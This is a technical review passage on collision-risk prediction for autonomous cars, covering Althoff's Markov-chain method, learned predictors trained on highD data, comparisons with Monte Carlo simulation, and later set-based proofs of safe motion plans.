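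Each prediction took 0.05 seconds on a single-core desktop computer, 200 times faster than real time. Part of this speed comes from deleting every entry of p below about 0.4% and rescaling the rest. This would be unacceptable in a proof of safety, but here the two extreme runs still cover the rare cases. Interaction between vehicles takes longer to compute. An 11-second prediction for a junction with four cars took 1.68 seconds, which is too slow if new sensor values arrive every half second.

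### Replacing the rules with recorded traffic

The predicted car behaves plausibly, but Althoff had no recordings of real drivers to check it against. He chose the motivation values, γ and the lane-change constants himself. He would have considered learning the driver model from data, and his research centre planned to record the trajectories for this with its own test cars.

*Prediction-Based Reachability Analysis for Collision Risk Assessment on Highways* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) keeps the update p(k+1) = Φp(k) but replaces Althoff's driver rules with an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. From the last two seconds of traffic, the network estimates how likely a car is to change lanes and how it will accelerate over the next two seconds. Wang and colleagues trained it on 135,531 samples from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways.

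The change loses much of the original method's computational efficiency. Their chain covers sideways as well as forward motion, so it has four variables, about half a million cells and 37 million possible transitions. Φ now depends on the network's latest prediction, so the car has to compute it while driving. They assume it has a powerful graphics processor for this.

They tested the method on 33 simulated crashes in which a slower car cuts in front of the autonomous one. Their estimate of the collision probability passed 20% an average of 0.76 seconds earlier than the estimate from Althoff's chain. They took that chain from a 2009 journal paper and say it leaves out lane changes, which the thesis includes. The thesis's version might not have done much better, though, because its formula would not have reacted to the other car's sideways drift either.

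A second paper, *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023), provides the comparison with real traffic that Althoff lacked. Wang, Li and colleagues ran several predictors on randomly selected highD trajectories and measured how much of the predicted probability fell in the car's actual cell and four neighbouring cells.

| Predictor | Keeping lane, 1.2 s ahead | Keeping lane, 2 s ahead | Changing lane, 1.2 s ahead | Changing lane, 2 s ahead |
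|---|---|---|---|---|
| Althoff's rules | 79% | 43% | 50% | 27% |
| Learned accelerations | 78% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Learned, with confidence weighting | 84% | 53% | 56% | 39% |

The learned accelerations alone made surprisingly little difference, and for lane keeping at 1.2 seconds they did slightly worse than the rules. Most of the gain came from confidence weighting, which makes the predicted distribution narrower or wider depending on how well it has matched the car's recent movement. In the highD examples that Wang and colleagues show, the weight moved to the narrowest distribution available. Their measure favours narrow predictions anyway, because a forecaster who is 60% sure of a position scores better on average by claiming to be certain. So Althoff's rules seem to have been reasonable for motorway driving over a second or two. The test is weak evidence about his usual horizons of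 five to ten seconds, or about junctions, where predictions depend much more on the rules.

Narrower predictions did help avoid false alarms. In a simulated cut-in that ended without a crash, the collision probability from Althoff's rules rose above 40%, while the confidence-weighted version peaked at 3%. Wang and colleagues also, like Althoff, first check whether a crash is possible. They compute in advance the situations in which the other driver could force a collision whatever the autonomous car did, and estimate a probability only for those situations.

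Some recent predictors do not use the grid. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses an LSTM to directly predict a bell-shaped distribution of each vehicle's future position. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which cites the work of Wang and colleagues, uses reachable sets learned during the drive. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) points out that large neural networks are hard to build into the optimization programs that plan a car's path, and describes a simpler Markov model as a promising alternative. In this model, drivers choose from a short, known list of decisions, and the car has to estimate only how likely each decision is.

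## Crash probability, its tests and the later move to guaranteed bounds

The Markov chains predict where each road user may be, and the safety check has to turn these predictions into a crash risk for the planned drive. Althoff, Stursberg and Buss described a way to do this in the journal paper *Model-based probabilistic collision detection in autonomous driving* (2009), and Althoff made it more accurate in his thesis.

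### From positions to a crash probability

Althoff divides the lanes into small patches. The Markov chain and the sideways distribution together give the probability that a road user's centre is in each patch at a given time. The autonomous car also has a spread of possible positions, because it cannot follow its plan perfectly. For one other road user, the crash probability is

p_crash = Σ p_overlap(g, e) · p_auto(g) · p_other(e),

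summed over every pair of patches. Here p_auto(g) is the probability that the autonomous car's centre is in patch g, and p_other(e) is the probability that the other road user's centre is in patch e. The factor p_overlap(g, e) is the chance that their bodies overlap if their centres are in those two patches.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the autonomous car is certain to be in one patch. The other car has a probability of 0.2 of being in the next patch, where the two cars would overlap in half of all positions, and a probability of 0.1 of being in a patch further away, where they would overlap in a tenth. The crash probability is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.11.

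To find p_overlap, Althoff places vehicle-sized rectangles at many points in both patches and counts how many pairs overlap. He does this in advance and stores the results for different distances, angles and types of road user. During the drive, the program skips pairs of patches that are too far apart for the rectangles to overlap.

Multiplying the two position probabilities assumes that the vehicles move independently. Althoff justifies this by assuming that the autonomous car sticks to its plan, so its small deviations don't depend on what others do. Other drivers are not independent of each other, since a driver brakes when the car ahead brakes. He therefore uses the formula only for crashes that involve the autonomous car. If there are several other road users, he adds up the probabilities of crashing with each. The sum can overstate the chance of hitting at least one of them, but only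 slightly if the probabilities are small.

Althoff calls the result a conditional crash probability, the probability of a crash at a given time if none has happened before. Suppose a drive contains two moments, each with a 10% chance of a crash if the car reaches it. The total chance of crashing is 19%, and the second moment contributes only 9 percentage points, because in 10% of cases the car has already crashed. Althoff's measure gives 10% for both moments, so a planner can rate them as equally dangerous.

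Althoff's calculation does not quite match this definition, which assumes that no crash has happened yet, because it keeps the cases in which the cars have already collided. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a parked car blocks the planned path, and that passing through the blocked spot would take two time steps. The formula gives 10% for each step. But if no crash happened in the first step, the path must be clear, so the true conditional probability for the second step is zero. The figures are useful as separate measures of danger at each moment, but they cannot be combined into the chance of crashing on the whole trip.

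### Two cars that can never collide

Althoff can compute the crash probability for single points in time or for whole time steps. Single points can miss a crash. Two oncoming cars, each travelling at 30 m/s, close 30 metres in half a second, so in the calculation they could pass through each other between one point and the next. Using each car's average distribution over the time step prevents this, but it can also count impossible crashes.

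In his example, two cars drive one behind the other at a constant 30 m/s, 10 metres apart. In half a second, the front bumper of the car behind moves from 0 to 15 metres, and the rear bumper of the car in front moves from 10 to 25 metres. Each bumper spends a third of the time between 10 and 15 metres, but the car in front leaves this stretch before the other reaches it. The averaged distributions do not record when each car was where, so the method multiplies 1/3 by 1/3 and gives a crash probability of 1/9. Counting only the cases in which the bumpers have crossed would halve this to 1/18, still far too high because the true probability is zero.

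The error disappears if the stored table also accounts for the vehicles' speeds. Althoff tried this and got more accurate results, but the computation became about 100 times slower, so he did not adopt it.

Althoff demonstrates the standard method on an autonomous car that plans to overtake a bicycle while another car approaches, which may turn left or right at a junction. Because he has no information about which way it will turn, he gives both options a probability of 1 to avoid understating the risk. The crash probability stays below 1% throughout. Predicting nine seconds took 0.75 seconds, of which 0.49 were spent computing the crash probabilities. This is twelve times faster than real time, but too slow if new sensor values arrive every half second.

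### Markov chains against Monte Carlo simulation

In the thesis, Althoff compares Markov chain abstraction with Monte Carlo simulation, the obvious alternative. Most of the results come from a bachelor's thesis by Alexander Mergel, which Althoff supervised. Althoff and Mergel later published an extended version as *Comparison of Markov Chain Abstraction and Monte Carlo Simulation*.

Althoff and Mergel first had to decide how the simulated drivers should behave. Researchers in earlier Monte Carlo studies of traffic had drawn each acceleration command independently and then given more weight to plausible sequences. Althoff and Mergel found that successive commands were still almost unrelated, as if drivers changed their minds every half second. Althoff's driver model produced more strongly related commands, which seems more realistic, although the two had no recordings of real drivers to check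 this.

They then predicted the position of a single car after five seconds. The car started at 15 to 17 m/s on a straight road with a 100 km/h speed limit. Their reference was a Monte Carlo simulation with ten million runs. The table converts their error measure into the share of probability that each method puts in the wrong cells. The Monte Carlo errors are averages over 100 repetitions.

| Method | Error, 5 m cells | Error, 1.25 m cells | Computation time |
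|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain, coarse grid | 10.9% | – | 0.030 s |
| Markov chain, fine grid | – | 1.4% | 0.417 s |
| Monte Carlo, 10,000 runs | 1.3% | 2.7% | 0.578 s |

The coarse chain is very fast but inaccurate. The fine chain is faster and more accurate than 10,000 Monte Carlo simulations. Since Monte Carlo errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, matching the fine chain's accuracy would take nearly four times as many runs and more than two seconds. The simulation times also depend on having a formula for the car's motion. With a numerical solver instead, the 10,000 runs took 3.44 seconds.

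For crash probabilities, however, Monte Carlo simulation did better than the Markov chain. The autonomous car drove at a constant 20 m/s behind a car that started about 22 metres ahead at 15 to 17 m/s. The fine chain needed 0.919 seconds to compute the crash probabilities for whole time steps over five seconds. A Monte Carlo simulation with 1,000 runs took 0.321 seconds and was very accurate, and even 100 runs, which took 0.069 seconds, gave good results. Monte Carlo simulation has the advantage because it moves both cars together and checks whether they touch. The chain must first compute where each car may be, which loses information about the cars' timing and exact positions.

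The thesis also tests the cruder rule from the 2009 paper, which set p_overlap to 1 whenever an overlap was possible. Counting the overlapping pairs instead gave much better results with the coarse grid and similar results with the fine grid.

Althoff and Mergel conclude that Markov chains are better for predicting positions and that Monte Carlo simulation is "clearly preferred" for crash probabilities. The test supports this preference for likely crashes, since the two cars would typically have touched after about four and a half seconds if both had kept their initial speeds. The probability of a rare crash is harder to estimate with Monte Carlo simulation. If the true probability is 0.1%, there is a 90% chance that 100 runs will contain no crash. Most of the risks in the overtaking example are roughly this small, so a planner comparing several fairly safe paths would need many more runs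 than this test suggests.

Another experiment in the thesis shows that the chains handle interaction between cars badly. Althoff used Monte Carlo simulation to imitate the chain model of one car following another. After five seconds, many of the simulated followers had driven through the car in front, mainly because the model averages over everything the leader might be doing and treats the two cars' positions as independent.

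### The test drive

Althoff also tested the method with measurements from MUCCI, an Audi Q7 that his research centre had converted for autonomous driving. MUCCI used cameras to detect lane markings and a laser scanner to detect other vehicles. On a test site near Munich, it drove behind a second autonomous car, MuCAR-3, which was following a human-driven car. MuCAR-3 then overtook the human-driven car, and MUCCI closed the gap.

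The program predicted five seconds ahead in about 0.1 seconds when it detected one vehicle and 0.15 seconds when it detected two, which is 30 to 50 times faster than real time. The test showed that the method could run quickly enough on real sensor data and exchange results with the car's other software. Because the cars could not yet drive in real traffic, the test did not check whether the predictions or crash probabilities were right.

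### Proving a planned drive safe

Buss, Althoff and Stursberg (2009), in *Safety Assessment of Driving Behavior in Multi-Lane Traffic for Autonomous Vehicles*, gave the "unsafe nature of road traffic" as their reason for using probabilities. Five years later, Althoff and Dolan used reachable sets to prove, while the car was driving, that its planned movements were safe in mixed traffic.

They did this partly by requiring proof only that the car will not cause a crash, a standard known as legal safety. Proving that no crash can happen is impossible, because anyone can drive into the car. Althoff and Dolan assume that other road users stay in the lanes they may use, do not reverse, and do not exceed the speed limit by more than a chosen margin. When the sensors detect that a road user has broken one of these rules, the car stops assuming that this road user will follow it but keeps the other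 assumptions. In the thesis, Althoff could not decide between this policy and one other.

They also require every plan to end with the car stopped in a safe place. The car always follows a plan already proved safe to the end. Meanwhile, the planner generates a new plan that branches off at a point the car will reach once the safety check is complete. If the new plan passes, the car switches to it. Otherwise the car stays on the old plan, and it brakes to a stop only if the planner keeps failing to find a safe replacement.

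The lane assumption addresses part of the 2010 objection that guarantees make a car too cautious, and the prepared stop addresses much of the rest. The car always has an approved path to follow, though it may have to slow down or wait when a check fails.

Both ideas had precedents in the thesis. It already combined lawful driving with repeated checks, and Althoff also suggested, as future work, a prediction horizon that covers the planned manoeuvre and a further manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe state, such as a standstill. The later work made these elements the basis of a proof.

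### The Cadillac test

Althoff and Dolan tested the method on a Cadillac at a former steel site in Pittsburgh. The car swerved into the next lane and back at 7.5 m/s to avoid a virtual obstacle. It did this 14 times on a stretch with potholes and loose tarmac and 13 times on a better surface. The other vehicles were also virtual, to avoid a real crash if something failed.

They considered three situations:

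- With an oncoming car 110 to 120 metres away, the check proved that the Cadillac could pass the obstacle safely.
- With the oncoming car 85 to 95 metres away, the check failed, and the Cadillac had to follow its earlier plan and stop behind the obstacle.
- In the third situation, the oncoming car left its lane after 5.9 seconds. The check dropped the lane assumption for that car and proved that the Cadillac could stop before the other car might reach it.

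Checking the 7.5-second manoeuvre took 4.2 seconds. Almost all of this time went into bounding the Cadillac's own motion by conservative linearization, allowing for sensor errors and a rough road. Bounding each of the other vehicles took only a few hundredths of a second. The front and rear limits for each vehicle again come from two extreme runs along the lane. The side limits come from a second model, which limits only the vehicle's total acceleration and keeps it on the road. Each model allows more than a real vehicle can do, so the true positions must lie in the region common to both.

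The method was too slow for emergencies. Althoff and Dolan estimate that a car needs an answer within about 0.1 seconds if a child steps into the road. They planned to store proofs for a few typical evasive manoeuvres in advance.

### Set-based prediction and fail-safe plans

Two of Althoff's later doctoral students developed the two halves of this approach. Koschi's *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning* (2021) covers the prediction of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Like Althoff, he thinks it too cautious to allow for every physically possible motion. He considers every motion that the traffic rules allow, including emergency braking and rapid lane changes, instead of using probabilities as Althoff did. He argues that predicting only the most likely behaviour may leave out what the other driver actually does.

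Koschi also accounts for road users that the sensors cannot detect. He places imaginary ones in every relevant hidden area, such as behind a parked van, and the car has to plan as if they were real.

He also argues for proofs on the grounds that accidents are rare. In the United States in 2015, an accident with casualties occurred about once every 1.8 million kilometres driven. At that rate, the chance of such an accident in five seconds at 50 km/h is roughly 1 in 25 million. The smallest nonzero crash probability that 1,000 simulations can return is 1 in 1,000. Such an estimate can help a car choose between plans, but it cannot show that the car is as safe as a human driver.

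In *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, Pek (2020) develops the standing emergency plan, which he calls a fail-safe trajectory. It leads to a state from which the car can remain safe indefinitely, so the guarantee holds beyond the prediction horizon. The check works with any planner. Pek tested it in more than a hundred runs with a BMW, including some in which the planner generated random paths and others in which it ignored other road users. The car drove only the paths that passed the check.

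The method does not depend on a trustworthy planner, so it also suits planners that use machine learning. Pek applies it to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, using lane changes as an example. The learned program selects a manoeuvre, and the car may carry it out only if the manoeuvre passes the safety check.

Pek also tested the method on recordings of real traffic and found that it did not make the car overly cautious. This is the most direct evidence against the 2010 objection, although recorded drivers cannot react to what the autonomous car does. Wang and colleagues still criticise reachability methods as too conservative because they can raise false alarms. The disagreement is partly about what the methods are for. A collision warning that sounds whenever a crash is possible would soon annoy the driver, whereas Pek's check can reject a plan without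 alarming anyone, as long as the car has a comfortable alternative.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee does not cover a driver who breaks a rule too late for the autonomous car to respond. Suppose the autonomous car is about to pass another car with 1.5 metres between them, and the other driver swerves towards it. At the thesis's maximum acceleration of 7 m/s², the other car crosses the gap in about 0.65 seconds. Dropping the lane assumption once the swerve is visible leaves the autonomous car almost no time to act. Such a crash can still happen under this method, but it counts as the other driver's fault.

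The proof also depends on correct bounds for sensor errors and disturbances. Althoff and Dolan took some of their bounds from the manufacturer's figures, using a range that should contain 99.7% of measurements. At a hundred independent measurements a second, one would fall outside this range about every four seconds. A single small excess will rarely matter, but the mathematical guarantee then does not strictly apply. They accept that bounds may hold only with a certain probability, in which case the guarantee also holds only with a certain probability.

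Probabilities therefore still matter, but engineers have to estimate how often the assumptions behind the proof fail rather than how likely a particular plan is to end in a crash. For a car that aims to match human drivers, these failures have to be very rare, and showing that they are takes a great deal of driving data.
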